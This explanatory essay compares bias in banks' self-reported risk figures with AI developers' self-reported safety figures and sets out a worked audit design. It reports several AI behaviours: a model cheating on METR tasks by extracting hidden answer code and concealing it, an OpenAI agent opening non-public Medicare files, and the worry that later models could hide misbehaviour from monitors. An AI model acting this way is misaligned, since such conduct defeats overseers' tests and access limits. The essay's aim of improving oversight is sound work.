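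Fees also hid trading losses, because the banks left fee income out of VaR but included it in the daily profits that regulators compared with VaR. Suppose a bank's correct VaR is $10 million and it earns a steady $2 million a day in fees. It then records an exception only when its traders lose more than $12 million, which happens about once in 380 days if trading results are normally distributed. The bank could report a VaR of $8 million, a fifth too low, and still have exceptions on exactly 1% of days. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks used profits that included fees and trading within the day, and that this can let faulty models pass.

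When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the average exception rate rose to about 1%. But the rates at the three most cautious banks hardly changed, so fees don't explain their high risk estimates. Those banks had less experience with risk models, and may have left a margin because they didn't trust the ones they had built. The backtest also encourages banks to leave a margin, since it penalises only risk estimates that are too low. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, named this one-sided penalty as a cause of the overstatement.

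The cluster of exceptions in 1998 looks more like honest error. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' models, which track thousands of prices, with a simple statistical model that used only the recent volatility of each bank's total profit. For four of the five banks that had exceptions, the simple model's VaR rose by 80% to 250% in the turbulent months, while the banks' own VaRs fell by up to 20% or rose by at most 30%. Regulation also contributed, by requiring banks to base their estimates on at least a year of market data. That rule stops a bank from using only a quiet month to lower its estimate, but it also slows an honest bank's reaction to a crisis.

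### Too little caution when capital is short

Begley and colleagues followed 16 large commercial banks from America, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, for a total of 497 bank-quarters. An honest bank should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. These banks averaged 0.54, which looks like good calibration, but the average combines very different periods:

| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter |
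|---|---|
| 2002–06 | 0.09 |
| 2007–09 | 1.52 |
| 2010–13 | 0.15 |
| Expected | 0.63 |

The financial crisis would have produced extra exceptions even if every bank had reported honestly, so Begley and colleagues tested whether a bank had more exceptions after its own capital had fallen. Taking more risk should not by itself change the count, because the bank should report a higher VaR and still have exceptions on 1% of days. They compared each bank with its own average and adjusted for whatever affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter.

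They estimate that such a bank understates its VaR by about 20%. This is plausible, since a normal distribution implies an 18% understatement for the same rise in exceptions. At the average capital requirement in 2008, a 20% understatement would reduce a bank's required capital by over $300 million.

A bank might have both low equity and many exceptions without intending to mislead. Suppose its model misses a risk in mortgage securities. The bank loses money, so its equity falls, and it has more exceptions the next quarter because the model is still wrong. Begley and colleagues think this unlikely because banks update their models often. But banks were required to use at least a year of data, which limited how fast they could update, and adjusting for market-wide shocks doesn't remove a mistake that only some banks made.

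They also used the edge of the green zone to separate the two explanations. A bank with several recent exceptions expects to land in the yellow zone whatever it reports next, so it has less to lose by understating its risk than a bank that can still stay green. They argue that the incentive to understate therefore jumps at this edge, but the quality of the models should not. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

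However, past exceptions are evidence of a bad model. Suppose nobody is cheating, 90% of banks have the correct exception rate of 1%, and the other 10% have faulty models with a rate of 4%. About a third of the banks with four to eight exceptions would then have faulty models, compared with fewer than 1% of those with three or fewer. The first group would average 1.3 exceptions in the next quarter and the second 0.6. The measured gap is much wider, but the higher group has only 24 observations, too few to show a sharp jump at the line itself.

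Other results make deliberate understatement more likely. The link between low equity and exceptions was nearly twice as strong after a bank's shares had fallen by 5% or more, when raising new capital is expensive. It was also stronger at banks with more trading, which save more by understating. Both patterns could arise partly because the crisis caught some banks unprepared. Stronger evidence is that the VaR of banks with low equity responded less to past market volatility, since a bank could lower its VaR by choosing volatility estimates that react slowly. Some of the understatement was probably deliberate, though the 20% may include a good deal of honest error.

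### Estimated defaults on loans

Since the late 2000s, many banks have also used their own models to estimate the probability that each loan's borrower will default within a year. Riskier loans require more capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied this change in *The limits of model-based regulation*, using records of individual German loans. They found that banks systematically understated risk, and did so more when they had more to gain.

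In an earlier version of their paper, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so a group of borrowers with a stated default rate of 1% would actually default at a rate of 1.5% to 2%. They also found that loans made under the model-based rules defaulted more often than other loans. A recession can make even honest estimates too low, but it doesn't by itself explain why banks with more to gain made larger errors.

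Regulators find it harder to catch an understated default rate than an understated VaR, because each loan provides only one outcome a year. If a bank has 1,000 independent loans and states a 1% default rate when the truth is 1.5%, about 15 borrowers will default in a year instead of ten. But a bank that correctly stated 1% would also have 15 or more defaults about one year in 12. Real loans also tend to go bad together when the economy weakens, so the regulator would need to see several good and bad years before ruling out bad luck.

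### Why both kinds of bias appear

The trading studies are consistent with each other if a bank's caution depends on how much it needs capital. A bank with plenty of capital loses little by reporting a high VaR and avoids trouble with its regulator. A bank short of capital gains more from reporting a low VaR, while the penalty stays the same and comes months later. By then the bank may have recovered, new capital may be cheaper, or the exceptions may never have happened. A penalty large enough to deter underreporting in ordinary years can therefore be too small in a crisis, when regulators most need accurate figures.

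Unintentional errors make the swing in banks' risk estimates larger. Models built on calm years are too cautious at first, because of fee income and the practice of simply adding separate risks together, and then react too slowly when volatility rises. In *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, a student research paper covering the financial crisis, Chen and Zheng counted 47 exceptions in 4,340 trading days at five Canadian banks, against an expected 43. The banks' large overstatement of risk in earlier years had disappeared, although the results differed from bank to bank.

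These figures show that bias at a fixed horizon can change sign when the forecaster's circumstances change. They don't show how bias changes as an outcome approaches, because VaR is always estimated one day ahead.

### Floors, desk-level tests and standard formulas

After the crisis, regulators reduced how much a bank can gain from its own risk estimates, mainly through the *output floor*. A bank must also calculate its capital requirement with the regulator's standard formulas, and its total cannot fall below 72.5% of that result. If the standard formulas give $10 billion and the bank's models give $6 billion, the bank needs $7.25 billion. Lowering its estimate from $6 billion to $5 billion would not change the requirement, but lowering it from $9 billion to $8 billion would reduce the requirement by $1 billion, so the floor limits understatement without eliminating it. The floor also raises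 the requirement for an honest bank whose true risk is very low.

The Committee also revised the market-risk rules, which now base capital on the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. This measure reflects how large the worst losses are, while the backtest still counts exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in the version effective from 2022, covers backtests of individual trading desks. Testing desks separately prevents an overcautious desk from hiding one that understates its risk. The guidance also covers which risks banks have enough price data to model.

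A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year. This limit is lenient, since by the same formula as before, a desk with a true exception rate of 5% has about an even chance of staying within it.

Adoption of the output floor has been slow. The European Union began phasing it in in 2025. In America, a 2023 proposal included a 72.5% floor, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), but met strong opposition. Regulators issued a replacement in March 2026 that includes a revised market-risk rule, according to Debevoise (2026), another law firm. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) proposes to remove banks' internal models for credit and operational risk. Comments closed on 18 June 2026, and final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild (2026), also a law firm.

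If regulators replace banks' own risk models with standard formulas, banks can no longer bias the models' estimates. But standard formulas group together loans with different risks, so a bank can hold the riskiest loans in each group without needing more capital. The change may therefore distort banks' lending instead of the figures they report.

### Why bank risk is unusually easy to check

Trading produces about 250 outcomes a year, yet the backtest still misses 44% of banks whose exception rate is double what they claim. A checker has less evidence when a company reports a much rarer kind of failure or has far fewer chances to observe it.

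Banks also cannot easily conceal a trading loss for long, because outside auditors examine the accounts it passes through. Banks have some freedom over when to record losses on assets that rarely trade, as Berkowitz and O'Brien point out, but most positions have a market price. A software company, by contrast, may be the only one that knows how often its product failed.

Finally, regulators gave all banks the same definition of an exception, which makes their counts comparable, though the trouble with fee income shows how much can still go wrong. AI developers mostly choose which failures to count and how to test for them. Their figures resemble the German default estimates more than daily VaR, because evidence against a flattering number accumulates slowly and the company that produces the number has the best access to the underlying data.

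## Safety figures that AI developers report about themselves

A company that releases a new AI model usually publishes a *system card*, which lists the model's test results and known risks. Some companies also publish *risk reports*, in which they argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Some figures in these documents take far longer to check than others.

Test scores are the quickest to check. If the questions are public and the model is on sale, anyone can rerun the test within days. It takes weeks to find out how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, for example by inventing facts, because the company has to release it first and then review a large sample of conversations. Those conversations are private, so usually only the company can do the count. Judgements about catastrophic risk may never be proved right or wrong. If a company puts the chance that its model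 will cause a disaster this year at one in 10,000 and no disaster follows, the true chance could still have been one in 100.

The figures people most want are often the hardest to check. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

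### Predicted and observed misbehaviour

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of model misbehaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checked each replacement for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The forecast for each behaviour was the share of replacements that showed it. After the release, the researchers graded the new model's real replies in the same way.

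For the model GPT-5.4, they used about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. These are seven of the 20 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
| Misstates or invents the results of its tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
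| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |

Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was right. This is weak evidence of a tendency to forecast too low, since 19 coin flips produce 12 or more heads 18% of the time. The tendency is clearer for the 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and harassment. Eight of those forecasts were too low, and together they came to 222 incidents per 100,000 replies, compared with 312 observed. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for two earlier models after the fact. Across all three models and the nine kinds of content they tabulate for each, 18 forecasts were too low and eight were too high.

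OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 would typically come out as 15 or 6.7. In one of the worst cases, Williams and colleagues underestimated the rate of the calculator trick by a factor of 21, and they say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

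They also compared their forecasts with the simple guess that each behaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. Under a version of the logarithmic score, the simulation beat this guess for 11 of the 20 behaviours but did no better on average. It beat the guess in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before the release which rates will change, so the result for those cases makes the method look more useful than it would have been at the time.

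The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that caused trouble in the past. Across the three releases, the simulation was right for 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content, and the usual test was right for seven. A company deciding whether to release a model could reasonably prefer the simulation for this purpose.

Most of the underestimation looks like honest error. Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its real conversations with users, which removes any difference in what users asked. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came from differences between the simulated setup and the real one, such as how the model's tools responded. The simulation also underestimated harassment by GPT-5.2, a model already in use, giving 37.6 incidents when the real rate was 56.0.

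A company could use such past misses to correct its next forecast. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 harassment forecast of 36.5 by the ratio of 56.0 to 37.6 raises it to 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. But the same correction would have lowered the sexual content forecast from 92 to 81 and made it less accurate, so a single past comparison is not a reliable basis for correction.

The dates of the forecasts matter too, because a forecaster who has seen the outcome can adjust the forecast to fit. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release and the end of the measurement period. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. In its summary, OpenAI calls the predictions "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the revision.

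The simulation's original forecasts scored slightly worse than an assumption of no change, and its revised forecasts seemed to score slightly better. Then the team found that someone had copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. With the correct rate, the simulation again scored slightly worse. The researchers published all of these results, which counts against the idea that they were trying to make the method look good, but outsiders have to take their word for when they first saw the data.

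The forecast and the observed rate can agree and both be wrong, because the same AI grader produced them. If it misses half of all false claims, it halves both rates and the forecast still looks accurate. The data also leave out part of OpenAI's traffic, including business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

A rate measured correctly in the second and third weeks after a model's release may still be a poor guide to the rate in the sixth month. In the earlier models, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during that time.

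OpenAI has since used similar forecasts in its system card for GPT-5.5, but for a quantity that is harder to check. The card predicts how often the model itself will produce unsafe replies, before OpenAI's other safeguards block some of them, and says that the rate users encounter should be lower. A low rate among users therefore wouldn't confirm the forecast, because the model could be producing more unsafe replies than predicted while the safeguards block the excess. To check the forecast, OpenAI has to record the model's replies before any are blocked.

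### Failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI says its simulation cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A popular model may answer that many messages in minutes, so a company also needs a way to estimate the risk of failures it has never seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to extrapolate from small tests to larger ones.

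A language model can give different answers to the same question, so even a question it refuses 100 times may have a small chance of producing a dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the question's *elicitation probability*. If a million questions each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one will produce a dangerous answer.

They looked at how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of questions, n, grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds, they found that −ln Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

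Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Then −ln Q, where Q is the threshold probability, falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third for each tenfold increase in the number of questions, it reaches 6.1 at 10,000 questions and 4.1 at 100,000. The most dangerous question in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, far higher than any question in the test.

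To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write many questions asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the measured results. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because counting every possible harmful answer would have taken much more computation.

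The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses were far larger than tenfold. A company can use such a forecast to judge whether a risk is nearer to one in 100 or one in a million, but not whether it has doubled.

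The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while an unbiased method would be too low half the time. The method therefore tends to overstate the risk, which is the safer mistake for a company deciding on a release. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the questions, was too low 72% of the time. Both biases come from the choice of formula, so a company can unintentionally understate its risks badly by choosing the wrong curve.

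In one application, Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to decide which of two AI models should write the questions in a search for dangerous answers. The overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. This is the closest any of these comparisons comes to a horizon effect, but Jones and colleagues measured length in questions rather than time. A busy service might receive 90,000 questions in a minute, while a small one might take a year to receive that many.

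All of these deployments were simulated, and the later questions came from the same source as the test questions. Real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, which could make the true risk higher than the forecast. The largest extrapolation was only a thousandfold, while Jones and colleagues note that companies answer billions of questions a day.

The method needs an estimate of the elicitation probability for each test question, which takes many repeated answers when the probability is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to estimate it with fewer answers. Researchers steer a copy of the model to give harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the normal model is to write it. This improves the estimate for a known question but doesn't show which questions people will ask.

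None of these comparisons shows whether developers' forecasts become more or less biased as the outcome approaches. All the GPT-5.4 forecasts concerned the same two weeks, and Jones and colleagues varied the number of questions, not the time between forecast and outcome. To measure such a change, a company would have to forecast the same rates six months, one month and one week before a release, keep all three forecasts, and repeat this for many releases.

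### How close outsiders can get

People outside an AI company cannot see its users' conversations, but some users have agreed to make theirs public. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of unwanted behaviour in those replies with OpenAI's private figures.

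For the three most recent models, the estimates were within about a factor of three of the private figures on average. For six behaviours that mostly occur when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, such as misreporting what a tool returned, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. Few people used ChatGPT for such tasks in 2023, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained only one or two user messages.

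Companies generally don't let outsiders read a model's full reasoning either, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to spot without it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest and otherwise misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Because an outside check of this kind can be off by a factor of three, it could expose a tenfold understatement of an ordinary chat failure but would probably miss a twofold one, which limits what it can deter. If a company reports ten incidents per 100,000 replies and an outsider finds 30, the company may be understating the rate, or the public conversations the outsider used may be unrepresentative, and only the company has the data to determine which.

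Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models made by four companies and had an OpenAI model judge them. They acknowledge that the judge might be biased towards OpenAI's models. Changing the judge hardly altered the ranking, but the second judge was also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. A test developed at Anthropic offers more reassurance, because it ranked the 11 models included in both tests in nearly the same order.

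### Three scores for one model

Even a test score can depend heavily on a definition. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that it completes half the time. The length is the time that a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

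| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

For example, if a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three, its success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 57% when the tester discards the tasks it cheated on and 70% when cheating counts as success. A change this large in the success rate on long tasks can change the time horizon by days of work. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

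The best rule for counting cheating depends on the question. Someone who wants to give the model work should count cheating as failure, because the work was not done. Someone worried about what the model is capable of has more reason to doubt that rule, since a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. The rule needs to be set before the test, because a company that chose among the three numbers after seeing them could change its reported result by a factor of up to 24 without stating anything false.

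METR's outside check still depended on OpenAI in two ways. First, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post because the company had shared confidential information. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked any that were based on non-public information. Second, METR relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied when it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

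### Companies that mark their own work

In autumn 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached this goal "according to our measurements". The paper describes the intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

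The definition doesn't state how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive, so it is hard to say what evidence would have shown that OpenAI missed its goal. The company did publish some of the relevant figures, including that a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with working "under human direction", but a reader who imagines handing over a three-day project and collecting the result would be misled.

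OpenAI also controlled the grading. An AI system classified whether each task had succeeded, and the published success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the uncertain tasks failed more often than the others, excluding them raises the success rate. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. The success rate is 75% without the uncertain tasks, but 60% if they all failed. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and argues that the law should require companies to track this kind of progress publicly.

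Anthropic published a more detailed measurement in the same month, but its own models did the rating. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic found Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth of five levels above zero on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. It means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

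IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 items. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level.

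Using a separate model for the rating means that the rater does not have to defend its own research, but two copies of Claude may share a tendency to overrate Claude's contribution. The headline index of 26% is also sensitive to small differences in judgement. More than 90% of the work was at level three or above, so at least 64% was at level three, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Rating a tenth of that work one level higher would raise the index to over 32%.

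It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would want the figure to be too high or too low. A high figure makes Claude more attractive to customers and supports the company's argument that the world may need to slow AI development, but it could also alarm regulators. Researchers studying analysts and banks could predict the direction of a bias from the forecaster's interests and then look for it, which is much harder when those interests conflict.

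Anyone with access to the task records could check the index fairly quickly. They could have people rate a random sample of a few hundred tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how often the two sets of ratings agree. The check is delayed by lack of access, not by the need to wait for an event. Comparing companies would still be difficult. OpenAI also used a classification from Epoch AI, but it sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, not by who led the work.

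Raj reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. This rate measures how often the monitor intervened, not how often an agent tried to do something harmful. If the monitor missed half of the harmful actions it now catches, the rate would be lower and would look better.

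The same problem affects the share of computing power that goes to safety. In one week of July, safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% when the company counted only research driven by AI. Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of a company's effort, since safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing many chips.

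### Judgements about catastrophic risk

For catastrophic risks, companies have to argue from indirect evidence, some of which is opinion. Part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey about how much AI was contributing to research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research in which calibrated answers to similar surveys were hard to get. METR also objects that AI might greatly speed up research before it can fully automate it, so showing that full automation is still some way off does not rule out the risk.

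Evaluators look at smaller incidents that might be early signs of a catastrophe, since they can't wait for the catastrophe itself. But a fall in the number of incidents is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

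An honest company reports only the incidents it detects. If it detects 80% of 100 incidents, it reports 80. If its next model also causes 100 incidents but conceals them well enough that the company detects only 20%, the company reports 20, and the new model seems four times as safe. Penalties for lying would not prevent this error, because the company reported every incident it found. The company could estimate its detection rate by planting known incidents and counting how many its staff find, although planted incidents may be easier to find than ones a capable model conceals.

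### Who is allowed to look

A self-reported count of safety incidents can look correct for months while being wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If OpenAI had published a count of such incidents in July, it would have left this one out in good faith, but from August leaving it out would have been deliberate. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need to know when the company found each incident as well as when it occurred.

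Evaluators who work inside a company could establish those dates. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to that of its employees. Raj adds that they are meant to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the main figures. They could repeat the ratings behind the automation index or look for incidents that the company's monitors missed. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluators can publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval, which METR could not always do.

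Some governments now have legal powers as well. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the state has to show what the company knew. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is little compared with what a leading developer could earn if a misleading figure helped it sell a model months earlier.

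The 15 days start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that rarely looks for incidents has little to report. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine the developers. It can therefore look for problems before a company reports them, if it has enough skilled staff to know what to ask for.

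Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits only from 2028. By then, a developer may have replaced the models in today's system cards several times, so auditors will be able to check today's figures only if companies keep the conversations and grading instructions used to produce them. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks damage to its reputation but faces no legal penalty.

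## A short-horizon check on a claimed failure rate, worked through

Suppose an AI developer claims that its new model will take a serious unauthorised action in at most 1 of every 100,000 agent sessions over the next 90 days. In an agent session, the model carries out a task with tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. The claim is hypothetical, but it resembles the figures in system cards. Ninety days is short enough for someone to check the claim before the developer replaces the model.

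### Terms to settle before the first session

The developer and an outside auditor start by defining "serious unauthorised action". It might mean that the model deleted, changed, sent or opened something without permission, and that repairing the damage would take a person at least an hour. The definition has to cover awkward cases, such as an action that a monitor blocks halfway, or a session in which the model deletes 400 files. Here, blocked attempts don't count, and each session counts at most once. Other rules would work too, as long as nobody can change them after seeing the records.

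They then decide which sessions count. A model that only answers questions can't delete anything, so the total should include only sessions in which the model could change something outside the conversation. Those should include sessions run by business customers and the developer's own staff, who may give the model the most access.

The claim runs from 1 January to 31 March, and the auditor counts the events on 30 April. Some events are discovered much later, as the Medicare incident was, so a second count in September would be worthwhile. The claim also has to be explicit about whether it covers an update released in February. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the time during which an audit finding counts as valid its *validity period*, and expects auditors to revisit the finding if the system changes.

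The developer will probably have to keep the records, because they contain customers' private work. But an outsider can keep a *hash* of each record, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone alters the file, its hash will no longer match the outsider's copy. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes using hashes in this way to preserve the evidence behind a safety certificate.

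Reading all 200,000 sessions at five minutes each would take nine full-time reviewers about a year, so an automatic monitor picks out suspicious ones. Reviewers who don't work for the developer then decide which of those are events.

Finally, the agreement states what happens if the developer fails the check. The developer might have to withdraw the claim, pay a fine or stop selling the model for some uses. Under Saparning's proposal, certificates would expire on a fixed date, and the issuer could suspend or revoke them after a serious incident. The paper reports no trial of the scheme.

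### What the check can detect

The auditor draws 200,000 sessions at random. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the auditor should find two events on average, but bad luck could easily produce three or four. They therefore agree that the check raises an alarm at six. If m is the expected number of events found, the chance of finding exactly k is approximately

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where m is the number of sessions times the true rate times the share of events that the monitor catches. The table gives the chance of an alarm.

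| True rate per 100,000 sessions | 200,000 sessions, alarm at 6 | Same, but the monitor catches half | 20,000 sessions, alarm at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as claimed) | 1.7% | 0.06% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 21% | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | 55% | 8% | 12% |
| 5 | 93% | 38% | 26% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 93% | 59% |

The large audit rarely flags an honest developer and nearly always flags one whose true failure rate is five times the claimed rate. However, it misses a developer whose true rate is twice the claim about four times in five. The Basel backtest of bank risk models has a similar weakness. The small audit flags honest developers just as rarely, but it misses three-quarters of those whose true rate is five times the claim.

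The penalty needed to deter a fivefold understatement depends on these figures. If the developer keeps its gain even when caught, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of about 1.1 times the gain with the large audit, 2.6 times if the monitor catches half of the events, and 3.8 times with the small audit.

If the auditor knows that the monitor catches half of the events, lowering the alarm threshold to four raises the 38% to 73% and still flags only 2% of honest developers. But if the monitor catches every event, the same threshold flags 14% of honest developers. Planting known events can help the auditor estimate what share the monitor catches.

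*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a more systematic way to use an imperfect monitor. An AI judge votes eight times on whether a reply is safe, the votes determine which replies people review, and the method limits the share of unsafe replies that go unreviewed. In its two test sets, 30% and 21% of the items were errors reviewers were looking for. If an event occurs only once in 100,000 sessions, reviewers would probably find too few cases to measure the monitor's misses this way.

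The table also assumes that events occur independently. Suppose they come in bursts of five, because one fault affects five sessions of the same customer. Suppose also that the auditor examines all the sessions of a few customers. Reaching six events then requires two bursts. An honest developer sets off the alarm 6% of the time, and a developer with a fivefold rate does so only 59% of the time. Drawing sessions at random from all customers mostly avoids this problem, because it rarely picks several sessions from one burst.

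### How much a clean record supports

A check that raises no alarm doesn't confirm the claim. If the auditor finds five events in 200,000 sessions, there is no alarm, but the true rate could still be as high as 5.3 per 100,000 at 95% confidence.

To support the claim at 95% confidence, the auditor needs a record that would be unlikely if the rate were any higher. If the true rate is r, the chance of no events in N sessions is (1 − r)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

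N ≈ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 sessions without an event. With one event, the requirement rises to about 474,000 sessions, and with two to about 630,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives a similar progression for a much looser standard, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence: 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do.

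A developer whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 sessions without a failure, although its claim is true. A developer with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. Requiring a clean record therefore makes the developer bear the risk that chance produces a wrong result, whereas an alarm at six events makes the public bear it.

The rule of three also requires the auditor to fix the number of sessions in advance. A developer who can start again after every event has a 64% chance of a clean run within 20 starts, even if the event rate is exactly 1 in 100,000.

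Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve the related problem of how likely the next session is to show a *kind* of failure that nobody has seen before. Their method doesn't fix the length of the test, and it works like a gambler's bet that new kinds of failure are rarer than some rate u. The gambler gains a little after each session without a new kind and loses much more when one appears. If new kinds are at least as common as u, the game is fair or worse for the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. The tester can therefore check after every session and stop as soon as the stake has grown that much.

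A gambler who bets the maximum every time, with u at 1 in 100,000, reaches 20 times the stake after about 300,000 clean sessions, the same number as in the rule of three. But the first new kind of failure then wipes out almost all of the gambler's money. Li and colleagues therefore spread the stake over bets of many sizes and starting times, which takes more sessions but allows for recovery. They prove that the resulting limit holds no matter when the tester stops. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than the limits from an older method, even a limit that did not allow for repeated looks. The proof assumes that the test tasks resemble later use, or that the tester knows how they differ.

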